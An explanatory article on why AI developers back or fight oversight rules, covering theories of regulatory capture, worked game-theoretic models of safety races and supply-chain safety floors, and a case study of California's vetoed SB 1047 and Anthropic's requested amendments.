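# Why AI developers support or oppose oversight rules

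## Who the rules bind and why a firm might want or fight them

Oversight rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are legal or agreed duties on the companies that develop it, such as publishing safety plans, reporting incidents, passing audits or limiting training. Many recent rules target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (the trained programs inside products such as ChatGPT). These companies have sometimes asked for rules and sometimes fought them, and observers disagree about why. When a large developer supports a bill, legislators have reason to ask whether the firm expects it to prevent harm or to burden a competitor, because the firm's motive affects how it would want the bill drafted.

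### The companies and their stakes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their leading models (the numbers that training adjusts) on computers they control, and sell access. They can see how customers use a model and can withdraw it. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the parameters, as Meta did with LLaMA 2 in July 2023. The policy researcher Dean Ball observed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that these developers often cannot monitor use at all. They also cannot guarantee other safeguards, because anyone who has the parameters can remove them, often with little computing power. A rule requiring developers to watch for dangerous requests therefore adds staffing costs for companies that keep their parameters private, but it may effectively ban open-weight releases.

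Chip makers, Nvidia above all, earn money whichever developer wins. A reporting duty on developers barely affects them, but an export ban takes away customers. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the data centres in which developers train and run models, and their interests are harder to separate from the developers'. Vipra and Korinek (2023) reported in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and become its exclusive cloud provider, that Alphabet had invested in Anthropic, which used Google Cloud as its preferred provider, and that Nvidia held stakes in several smaller laboratories. A company with such ties may oppose a rule that does not apply to it, because the rule would slow a customer it partly owns.

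Most start-ups don't train models near the frontier. They build products on other firms' models, so they care about paperwork and about whether capable open-weight models stay available. Venture investors share these concerns because they hold shares in many start-ups. Trade associations speak for members with conflicting interests, and a member can let the association oppose a bill while saying nothing itself.

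### The kinds of rule, and whom they cover

Disclosure rules make a developer publish what it does about risk. For example, California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments with each new frontier model (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The law also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

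An audit rule requires an outside examiner to check a firm. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 included such a rule, but a State Assembly committee delayed it to 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties. Licensing goes further, since a firm may not act until the government gives permission. Liability makes a firm pay for harm after it has caused it. Export controls forbid selling certain goods to certain countries, as the United States has done since October 2022 with advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment bound for China.

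Lawmakers mostly decide who falls under such rules by training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute roughly tracks capability, that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that a cloud provider can confirm it without learning the developer's secrets. They add that compute also tracks cost, so a threshold spares small firms without a separate size test. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, required developers to notify the government and share safety test results for models trained with more than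 10^26 operations.

Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 10,000 such chips running for a year, and a run of 10^25 would need about 1,000.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in large training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, training runs would cross the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds in roughly 20 months. Ball argues that a fixed threshold will therefore eventually cover smaller firms that may lack the means to comply. He adds that some thresholds missed models whose abilities came from heavy training after the main run, and he would regulate the company instead of the model. Heim and Koessler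 would use the threshold as a first filter that triggers scrutiny, then use closer tests of what a model can do to determine which precautions follow.

SB 53 uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about new models and report critical incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, are classed as "large" and must also publish a risk framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

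A rule is asymmetric if its duties differ with a firm's size. Duties can also differ with nationality, as in export controls, or with place in the supply chain, as when a law applies to businesses that build on a model but not to the model's maker. A symmetric rule puts the same duty on every competitor, but the burden can still be unequal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018, applies to companies of all sizes. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) estimated that it cut the profits of firms operating in the EU by 8% on average, and by almost double that among small technology companies. Surveys cited by MIT Sloan put the cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and midsize firms and up to $70 million for larger ones. On those figures, a company with fifty times the revenue of a smaller rival would pay more in total but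 a smaller share of its revenue.

### Competing explanations of a firm's position

Compliance cost is the simplest explanation. A firm opposes rules that are expensive for it and is indifferent to rules that require what it already does. Small firms should therefore object most to duties with a high fixed cost, such as expensive monitoring or dedicated testing laboratories. A study described in ProMarket, the magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, predicted that large and small firms' lobbying would differ most over these duties. The largest AI developers should also object little to much of SB 53 because, according to its findings, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published risk frameworks.

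The theory of regulatory capture goes further and predicts that firms will want the rule. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and have it run for their benefit. (He never used the word "capture" for this, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.) He reasoned that a powerful industry would ask the state for rules instead of cash because newcomers would arrive to share the cash, while control over entry would keep them out. He therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will seek such control. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

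A narrower version is raising rivals' costs, which *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) sets out as a theory of how firms exclude competitors. A firm gains if a rule costs its competitors more than it costs the firm itself, even if the rule shuts no one out. It can gain at once, because rivals with higher costs cut output and raise prices. The American appliance maker Whirlpool, for example, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency standards. An AI developer could do the same by promoting its own safety procedures as the legal standard. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that large technology companies often do this, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or a different technical design will struggle to comply.

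Both theories predict that a large developer will favour licences and heavy fixed duties. They also predict that it will resist exemptions for small firms, since these let in competitors the rule would otherwise keep out. Stigler explains why such exemptions can appear anyway: small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. When the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest 3.8%. So a small-firm exemption in an AI law does not by itself refute capture, though large firms asking for one would be evidence against it.

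Stigler's general claim is too strong, as another ProMarket essay argues. The economist Sam Peltzman's milder view is more useful here. He holds that a rule can bring real gains in safety and still favour big firms, as the blog Conversable Economist reported in *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Drug approval does both, as did the American banking reforms of 2010, whose administrative costs drove many smaller banks out of business. So evidence that an AI rule helps incumbents does not show that it fails to protect people.

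Ball disputes that the theory fits this industry. Technology firms, he writes, have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades; they have more often worked around existing law, as Amazon did with antitrust. He worries more about teachers, hospitals, lawyers and media companies, who stand to lose work to AI and would have one place to lobby for limits on it if there were a central regulator. On this view, an AI company may oppose a new agency because it fears that other groups would capture it. Ball offers little evidence for his historical claim beyond the Amazon case, and Dickinson's account of California's 2018 privacy act describes different behaviour. The technology industry did not ask for that law, but once it was coming, industry groups worked to shape the bill instead of trying to kill it, and they secured softer duties and favourable definitions. The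 two accounts are compatible if firms seldom lobby for new barriers but readily shape rules that are already coming.

Self-interest and principle can also work together. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) takes its title from laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more liquor when the bars are shut. Regulators go along because a simple, uniform rule is easy to enforce. According to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers & Baptists*, Yandle later concluded that social regulation lasts only when both groups demand it. In AI, the Baptists would be researchers and campaigners who fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be firms that a given safety rule happens to suit. The theory predicts that bills backed by only one group will fail or not last, but it doesn't imply that the Baptists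 are wrong about the danger.

The privacy act illustrates another motive, which is to prevent a stricter law. California's legislators passed it in a hurry because a wealthy property developer was funding a stricter ballot initiative, which they could not have amended once voters approved it. A firm with this motive supports a moderate bill only while a harsher alternative looks likely.

A careful firm has a reason to want rules for careless ones, because if one company's model causes a disaster, customers and governments may turn against the whole industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that the law should impose safety standards because other developers might not adopt the ones OpenAI used. Vipra and Korinek report this statement with some suspicion, and a firm that wanted to burden its rivals could make the same argument. One way to tell the motives apart is to offer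 a version of the rule that works but costs competitors little. A firm worried about accidents should accept it gladly.

Liability can matter more to a developer than paperwork. A developer may find reporting cheap and still fight a bill that lets injured people sue, because nobody can put an upper limit on the damages. Protection from liability can also win developers' support for oversight, and Ball's proposal relies on this. Developers would volunteer for certification by private bodies under government supervision, and in return the law would shield them from tort claims (private suits for harm) over customers' misuse of their models. If liability is firms' main concern, they should accept demanding duties that come with such a shield and reject light ones that expose them to lawsuits.

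A firm's reputation matters to business customers who want a dependable supplier and to staff who could work elsewhere. A firm motivated by reputation would likely endorse rules publicly when customers or employees are paying attention, and put less effort into technical clauses that outsiders never read.

Some executives may believe what they say about the risks, but belief need not lead them to support rules. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint, partly because they select leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI. A sincere fear of foreign rivals can also lead firms to oppose rules, though it is a convenient argument too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes companies that invoked such rivalry while asking for relief from rules at home. A firm would show conviction, whether for or against rules, by keeping its position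 when its market share changes or by taking one that costs it money its rivals do not have to spend.

### Statements, amendments and money

A chief executive's call for regulation fits nearly all of these explanations, so it is weak evidence for any of them. The speaker gives up nothing by making it and doesn't commit to any particular clause. In 2023 the heads of Google and OpenAI both asked for more regulation of AI (OpenAI's position has since shifted). Yet Vipra and Korinek report that Google, Microsoft and others had also pressed the EU to put duties on the businesses that use general-purpose models instead of on the companies that make them.

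A position on a named bill is firmer evidence of what a firm wants, because the firm has to respond to the text as written. A requested amendment is better still, since it identifies the clause the firm wants changed. A firm that wants the damages provision deleted is worried about lawsuits, and one that wants a small-company exemption removed is thinking about its competitors. Payments to lobbyists or campaigns show that a firm cares enough to spend money, but often don't show what it wants. US lobbying reports list the subjects a company raised but frequently omit which side it took. The ProMarket study had to search the reports for phrases such as "Worked in support of GMO labeling legislation" before it could count a company for or against.

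## How shared and one-sided rules change a firm's choices

Whether a developer gains from an oversight rule depends partly on who else must obey it. A firm may be unable to afford a precaution if its rivals skip it, but profit from it if everyone takes it. Economists study such cases with games, which are simple models that list each firm's choices and what it earns under every combination of choices. A game can show what a profit-seeking company in that position would want, but not why a particular company backed a bill.

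### Two firms in one market

In an invented example, two developers share a market worth 100 in revenue. Complying with a safety rule costs each firm 10, whatever its size. An accident at either firm costs both of them money because customers lose confidence in the whole industry. Expected accident losses are 30% of each firm's revenue if neither complies, 15% if one does, and zero if both do. A firm that complies alone releases its products later and loses 20 in revenue to its rival.

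Suppose two firms each start with half the market and revenue of 50. If neither complies, each keeps 70% of its revenue, or 35. If both comply, each pays 10 for compliance and keeps 40, so both gain from a rule that binds both. If only one complies, its revenue falls to 30, and it keeps 15.5 after losing 15% of that revenue to accidents and paying 10 for compliance. Its rival has revenue of 70 and keeps 59.5.

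Without a rule, neither firm will comply, because complying lowers a firm's payoff by 19.5 whatever its rival does. The payoff falls from 35 to 15.5 if the rival doesn't comply, and from 59.5 to 40 if it does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each firm's best choice leaves both with 35 when they could each have had 40. A fine of 20 for non-compliance would exceed the loss from complying, so both firms would comply. A firm in this market could therefore sincerely ask the government for that fine and still refuse to comply without it.

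Even if a firm that complied alone kept all its customers, it would end up with 32.5, less than the 35 it gets by doing nothing, because it pays the whole cost of complying while its rival gets half the benefit of fewer accidents.

Now give one firm 80 of the revenue and the other 20, and leave the cost of compliance at 10 each.

| | Leader | Smaller firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 56 | 14 | 70 |
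| Rule binds both | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Smaller firm exempt | 49.5 | 25.5 | 75 |

Only the leader wants the shared rule. The leader pays 10 to avoid accident losses of 24, while the smaller firm pays 10 to avoid losses of 6. A firm needs revenue of more than about 33 to gain from the rule. The leader's whole gain comes from having fewer accidents, and the rule moves no customers from one firm to the other. But a legislator who saw the leader lobbying for the rule and the smaller firm fighting it might suspect the leader of trying to raise its rival's costs. Knowing which firms support a rule is therefore not enough to identify their motive.

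Exempting the smaller firm from the rule reverses the two firms' positions. Suppose the smaller firm uses its faster releases to take 10 of revenue from the leader. The leader now has revenue of 70, loses 15% of it to accidents and pays 10 to comply. It would rather have no rule at all, while the smaller firm does better than it would under a shared rule or no rule. The leader opposes the one-sided rule because it loses customers. If no customers moved, it would earn 58 and still prefer the one-sided rule to no rule. It prefers no rule once it expects to lose more than about 2.4 of revenue to the smaller firm.

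The firms' combined earnings are highest under the shared rule, so the leader could pay 5 towards the smaller firm's compliance and both would still be better off than with no rule. The smaller firm would also support the rule if it had a lighter duty that cost it less than 6 and still prevented the accidents.

These payoffs include only the firms' own losses. With equal shares, the firms gain from a shared rule only if accidents would otherwise cost them more than 20% of their revenue. Their losses may be well below that level when most of the harm falls on people who cannot sue or take their business elsewhere. Both firms would then oppose a rule that benefits the public, even though it treats the two firms identically.

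### When one firm builds on another's model

Many AI companies are each other's suppliers and customers, so a rule can also favour one part of the supply chain over another. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a firm G that makes a general-purpose model and a firm D that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for G, D or both. The firms then agree how to divide the revenue from the finished product, after which G builds the model and D improves it. If either firm refuses to take part, both earn nothing.

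In the simplest version safety is the product's only quality, and the firms' payoffs are:

U_G = δrβ1 − c0β0²

U_D = (1−δ)rβ1 − c1(β1−β0)²

U_G and U_D are the payoffs of G and D. β0 is the safety level G builds into the model, and β1 is the safety level of the finished product after D's work. r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, and δ is the fraction of revenue G receives. c0 and c1 set how expensive safety work is for G and D. The cost grows with the square of the work, so each further unit of safety costs more than the one before.

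To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose r is 4, c0 and c1 are both 1, and δ is fixed at 1/2, although the firms in the paper bargain over δ. Each firm then receives 2 for every unit of final safety. D moves last and adds safety until any more would cost it more than it would earn, which happens after one unit. G makes the same calculation and also contributes one unit. The product reaches a safety level of 2, and each firm earns 4 and spends 1.

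| Rule | Safety built by G | Final safety | G's payoff | D's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Floor of 1.9 on D | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 1.5 on G | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Floors of 2 on G and 4 on D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The floor of 1.9 on D lowers the product's safety from 2, the level the firms were already reaching, to 1.9. G stops doing safety work because D must now reach 1.9 whatever G does. This saves G a cost of 1 and loses it only 0.2 in revenue. D has to supply all the safety itself and spends 3.61 of its 3.8 in revenue on it. It stays in the market because it still makes a profit of 0.19. With these numbers, any floor on D between 1.5 and 2 reduces safety in this way. Laufer and colleagues prove that some such floor exists however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

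A floor on D above 2 raises safety, but G can still pass most of the work to D. With a floor of 2.5, G contributes just enough (about 0.26) to keep D from leaving. G earns about 4.9 and D earns nothing. A model maker therefore has a financial reason to want duties placed on its customers. According to Vipra and Korinek, Google, Microsoft and others sought such duties in Brussels, though the companies may have done so for other reasons.

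If only G is regulated, it must do more work than it would choose and loses 0.25, while D gains 1 from receiving a safer model. G would probably lobby against this version, and D would probably support it.

With floors on both firms, safety doubles and each firm earns 4 instead of 3. An informal promise could not have achieved this. If G built two units of safety on trust, D would add only one, earn 5, and leave G with 2. G can foresee this, so it builds less. The rule prevents D from stopping short, so G can invest without that risk. Laufer and colleagues call such regulation a commitment device and suggest that it may explain why some firms openly ask for rules. Their general proof covers small increases above what the firms would do anyway. A high enough floor would drive the firms out of the market.

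Fixing δ leaves out a defence that D has in the paper. There, the firms negotiate their shares after learning what the rule will be, so D could ask for a larger share to cover its extra costs. Simulations with several standard bargaining models still produced both floors that backfired and floors that helped both firms.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that safety earns revenue. If customers paid nothing for it (r = 0), G would build no safety without a rule, so a floor on D could not make it cut back. A floor on both would only add costs, and neither firm would want it. The firms' shared interest in tougher rules thus depends on customers who notice safety and pay for it. Customers may not do so, because, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, they cannot inspect a complex AI model, just as they cannot inspect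 aviation software. If so, firms may see no profit in rules that set a safety standard until other rules inform customers about safety.

Laufer and colleagues also simulated products with two attributes, safety and performance. In simulations where the rule covered only the business using the model (D), the model's maker (G) worked only on performance and left safety to D. This resembles the backfiring result and suggests that a rule covering only the businesses that use a model may give its maker little reason to make the model itself safer.

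### Releasing early or waiting

The model of G and D has no rival model maker, so there is no pressure to hurry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds a rival. Two identical firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe. In the first period, each firm can release its product or hold it back and test it. Release reveals whether the product is safe. If the product is unsafe, it causes harm, and the firm pays for part of that harm and withdraws the product. A firm that releases a safe product early keeps more than half the market when its rival follows.

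This can lead to a release that both firms would rather avoid. Suppose, for example, that a safe product earns its maker 1 per period, an unsafe one costs it 1, and each product has a 52% chance of being unsafe. Releasing early then loses 0.04 on average. Suppose also that testing would catch every fault, so the firms learn nothing extra from an early release. The two firms would then make more money in total by waiting.

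Going first nevertheless brings an advantage if both products turn out to be safe, which we can put at a probability of 35.5%. How large the advantage is depends on how much of the market the early firm keeps:

- If it keeps 75%, going first is worth about 0.089, more than the expected loss. Each firm releases early whatever the other does, and each ends up 0.02 worse off than if both had waited.
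- If it keeps 60%, going first is worth about 0.036. That is too little to justify releasing alone. But when both firms release they split the market and the expected loss, which falls to 0.02 each, so a firm that expects its rival to release will do so too. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.
- If it keeps 55%, going first is worth less than 0.02, and both wait.

At 60%, each firm would wait if it were confident that the other was waiting, so a believable promise to wait might be enough. At 75%, a firm would release even if it knew its rival was waiting. Only an enforceable rule, such as a law, would make both wait, and both would profit from it.

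Choi and colleagues find that similar products make a race more likely. If two systems use the same methods, they will tend to be both safe or both unsafe. A firm with a safe product is then more likely to face a rival that also has one, so getting ahead of that rival is worth more.

Similarity can also have the opposite effect when tests are poor. A firm can learn about its own product at no cost by waiting to see what happens to its rival's. Both firms may then hold back even though releasing would raise their combined profit. In that case, a compulsory delay would not benefit the firms, and they would have good commercial reasons to oppose it. The public might still want the delay if an accident would do great harm.

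Liability can correct some of these choices. In the single-firm version of their model, Choi and colleagues show that the firm's interest matches society's when its liability equals D/(1+C). Here D is the total harm from an unsafe product, not a firm, and C is consumers' benefit from a safe product, with the firm's profit set to 1. If consumers gain as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay for half the harm because it receives half the benefit. With two firms, the same liability aligns their combined interest with the public's, but each still wants to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for both liability and direct rules on risky releases.

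Their model assumes that a firm can withdraw a faulty product before it does more damage. That is realistic for a developer that only sells access to its AI model, but not for one that releases the model's weights.

### When a rule costs more than it saves

A race can also be worth its risks. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when it is, using a model in which developers compete for a large prize. Careful developers take every precaution, while reckless ones skip them all and move s times as fast. The reckless developers risk a disaster, with probability p, that wipes out their winnings. The model uses evolutionary game theory, so developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more rather than calculate the best one.

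Suppose s is 1.5 and the prize is worth 1 per round at the careful pace. If the prize is large and near enough to outweigh everything else, two careful developers share it and get 0.5 each. Two reckless developers share it sooner and get 0.75 × (1−p) each. Developers as a group therefore do better with precautions if p is above 33%.

But the group's interest doesn't determine which strategy spreads. When a careful developer meets a reckless one, the careful one gets nothing and the reckless one gets 1.5 × (1−p). If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, it can expect 0.25 by being careful and 1.125 × (1−p) by being reckless, so being careful is better for it only if p is above 78%. For any speed s, the group does better with care when p is above 1 − 1/s, but the individual developer does better only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

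When the risk is between 33% and 78%, developers would all be better off being careful but tend to become reckless, and a rule can help them. Above 78%, they are careful anyway, so the rule changes little. Below 33%, speed is worth the risk to them, and enforcing precautions lowers their average payoff. Han and colleagues call this range the innovation zone and warn of over-regulation there. In a longer race, where the prize is remote, earnings along the way matter more, careful strategies tend to prevail, and under some conditions developers take fewer risks than would be best for them.

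A regulator would need to know both the risk and the gain in speed to aim a rule at the right range, but it seldom knows both early in a technology's life. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way around this problem. Before each race, developers can promise to be careful, and the promise takes effect only if both sides make it. If a developer then breaks it, the other developer or an outside body imposes a penalty that slows the violator's work. A developer that never promised faces no penalty for being reckless.

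This arrangement protects careful developers from being undercut, because they take precautions only when their rival has also signed. In the simulations, it produced more safety in the middle range than punishment alone, without suppressing risk-taking where the risk was low. The penalty is essential because some developers would otherwise sign to exploit those who kept their word. The result supports rules that firms opt into together, as long as someone can detect a breach.

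However, "welfare" in the basic model is the developers' average payoff. A 30% chance of disaster falls in the innovation zone only because the disaster is a developer losing its own winnings. If bystanders faced the same odds of serious harm, the threshold would need to be much lower. Han and colleagues report that their results hold when developers share the setback among themselves, but that still differs from harm to people who had no chance of winning the prize.

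### How people play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of this race on people. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Against a Safe rival, it earned 2.4 compared with 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe rival, it earned 2 compared with 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional round, averaging nine rounds in total. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split it.

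The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, someone who played Unsafe half the time under the 60% cap had a 30% chance of a setback. Losers faced no such risk and kept their earnings.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions: people would play more safely under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and a person's general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

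The payoffs may help explain why the higher cap made no difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, playing Safe throughout earns 59, counting half the prize. Playing Unsafe once wins the whole prize, with an expected payoff of about 103 under the lower cap, where the setback risk is under 7%, and about 99 under the higher one, where it is 10%. A player tempted to play Unsafe once would therefore be tempted under either cap. The same could be true under a liability law that scales damages to how often a firm cut corners, if a single shortcut is enough to win a market.

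The rival's last move did predict people's choices, although Fernández Domingos and Han found this in an exploratory analysis, not a planned test. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were a little under twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Evidence about being ahead or behind was weaker. Players with a lead tended to play more safely after a round in which both had played Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). It did not hold for players who had just played Unsafe themselves. The researchers describe these results as associations, not causal effects, so the word "drives" in the paper's title is too strong.

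Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, rebuilt the game for AI language models and compared them with the human players. People chose Unsafe in 56% of their decisions over the first five rounds, and winners chose it 16 percentage points more often than losers. This is compatible with leaders being cautious, because players get ahead by playing Unsafe. The language models' rates ranged from 17% to 83%, and models with similar averages could respond differently to a rival. Simulated companies run by such models would therefore be a poor guide to how people play this game, let alone to how real companies behave.

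No participant in the human experiment played under a shared rule, and every pair faced the same competitive pressure. The results fit the idea that people cut corners when a rival does. If that is right, rules that reveal and restrain rivals' conduct would be more useful than heavier penalties alone. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore recommend monitoring and credible commitments, but they have not tested either.

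### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, list five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. The numbers in parentheses are earnings in the invented market with two equal firms, which has no number for trust. Cooperation is more likely when developers trust one another to keep their side, when they gain a lot by cooperating together (here both earn 40), and when failing to cooperate is bad for everyone (here both earn 35). It is also more likely when a firm loses little if its rival lets it down (here it falls from 35 to 15.5) and gains little by letting its rival down (here it rises from 40 to 59.5).

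By this measure, the invented market is a poor setting for voluntary cooperation. The shared gain is only 5, while a firm stands to lose 19.5 if its rival breaks the deal or gain 19.5 by breaking it first. Trust alone would not be enough, since a firm that is certain its rival will comply still earns most by cheating. A rule can reduce the gain from cheating through fines, and it can reduce the loss from being let down by suspending a firm's duties when its rival stops complying. Audits help firms trust each other, and firms could also share their safety plans directly, although antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. If a rule exempts one rival, the firm it binds is still exposed to the loss that a shared rule would have prevented.

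The need for these rules depends on how much a company gains by being first. Askell and colleagues point out that being first is often no advantage in business, because later firms can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. They say their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, in which going first brings at least a moderate benefit. They also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can make it come true.

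All these games take the rule as given and leave out lobbying, though firms in the unequal market would have reason to lobby. The leader would pay up to 14 to get the shared rule, and the smaller firm would pay up to 4 to stop it. With the exemption, the smaller firm would gain 11.5 and the leader would lose 6.5. A small change in the rule's text can therefore reverse both which firm has more reason to spend money and which side each firm takes. The games also leave out the investments that tie cloud companies to developers.

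Most of the games also start with evenly matched players, unlike the leader and laggard in Stafford and Trager's work on technology races, and assume that everyone agrees about the odds. In the equal market, a developer that expects accidents to cost 30% of its revenue without a rule would expect to earn 5 more with a shared rule, while one that expects them to cost 10% would expect to earn 5 less. Two firms with the same costs, customers and legal duties could therefore disagree about whether to support the same bill.

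## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

Leading AI developers disagreed about SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The bill aimed to make developers guard against catastrophes caused by their largest models. Most state AI bills dealt with what a system produces, such as misinformation or biased decisions. SB 1047, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out, mainly regulated how companies develop a model, with duties that began before training.

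The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. Wiener amended it heavily in August. The Assembly then passed it by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the new version by 30 to 9, with more senators opposed than in May even though the bill was now milder. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

### Duties, penalties and liability

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section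 Summary*.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control. The developer would also have had to publish a safety and security protocol describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and the bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes by a model acting with little supervision. A developer would not have been responsible if its model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

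The bill would have required developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2026 and to report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers to the state.

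The bill would have let the Attorney General sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought unlimited damages, including punitive damages.

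Liability depended mainly on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A court could consider the quality of the developer's protocol and compare it with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers, including licence terms that passed it to businesses building on the model.

### The amendments Anthropic asked for

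In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only if the legislature amended it. The version then before the Assembly would have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance on safety protocols. The state could have sought large penalties from a company whose protocol it considered inadequate, even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic argued that researchers did not yet know which precautions worked, so the state could easily require the wrong ones. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

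Anthropic proposed to let each company write its own protocol. Before any harm occurred, the state would step in only if a company failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener liked most of these proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. He later said his August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The table compares the company's main requests with the bill the legislature passed.

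| Anthropic's request | Bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another agency took over some of its powers |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Large penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but court orders available earlier |
| Consider the protocol's quality when judging liability | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Delete a rule on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Deleted |
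| Count fine-tuning as a new model only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Above $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Delete customer checks by cloud companies | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept at 72 hours |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Not narrowed as Anthropic wanted |

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The company valued the requirement that developers adopt safety protocols and be honest about them, because some developers still had none and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. It also expected the prospect of liability to improve the protocols. It still worried that the state could bring back detailed standards through its rules for auditors, who would have to judge whether a developer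 had taken reasonable care. The letter did not endorse the bill, which is consistent with Anthropic's warning in July that it might not support a version with only some of its proposed changes.

Anthropic asked the state to abolish a regulator and to let the threshold for covered models rise, which would have exempted more companies. These requests don't look like an attempt to keep competitors out. Anthropic also asked for developers to share liability after a catastrophe, so fear of lawsuits was not its main concern.

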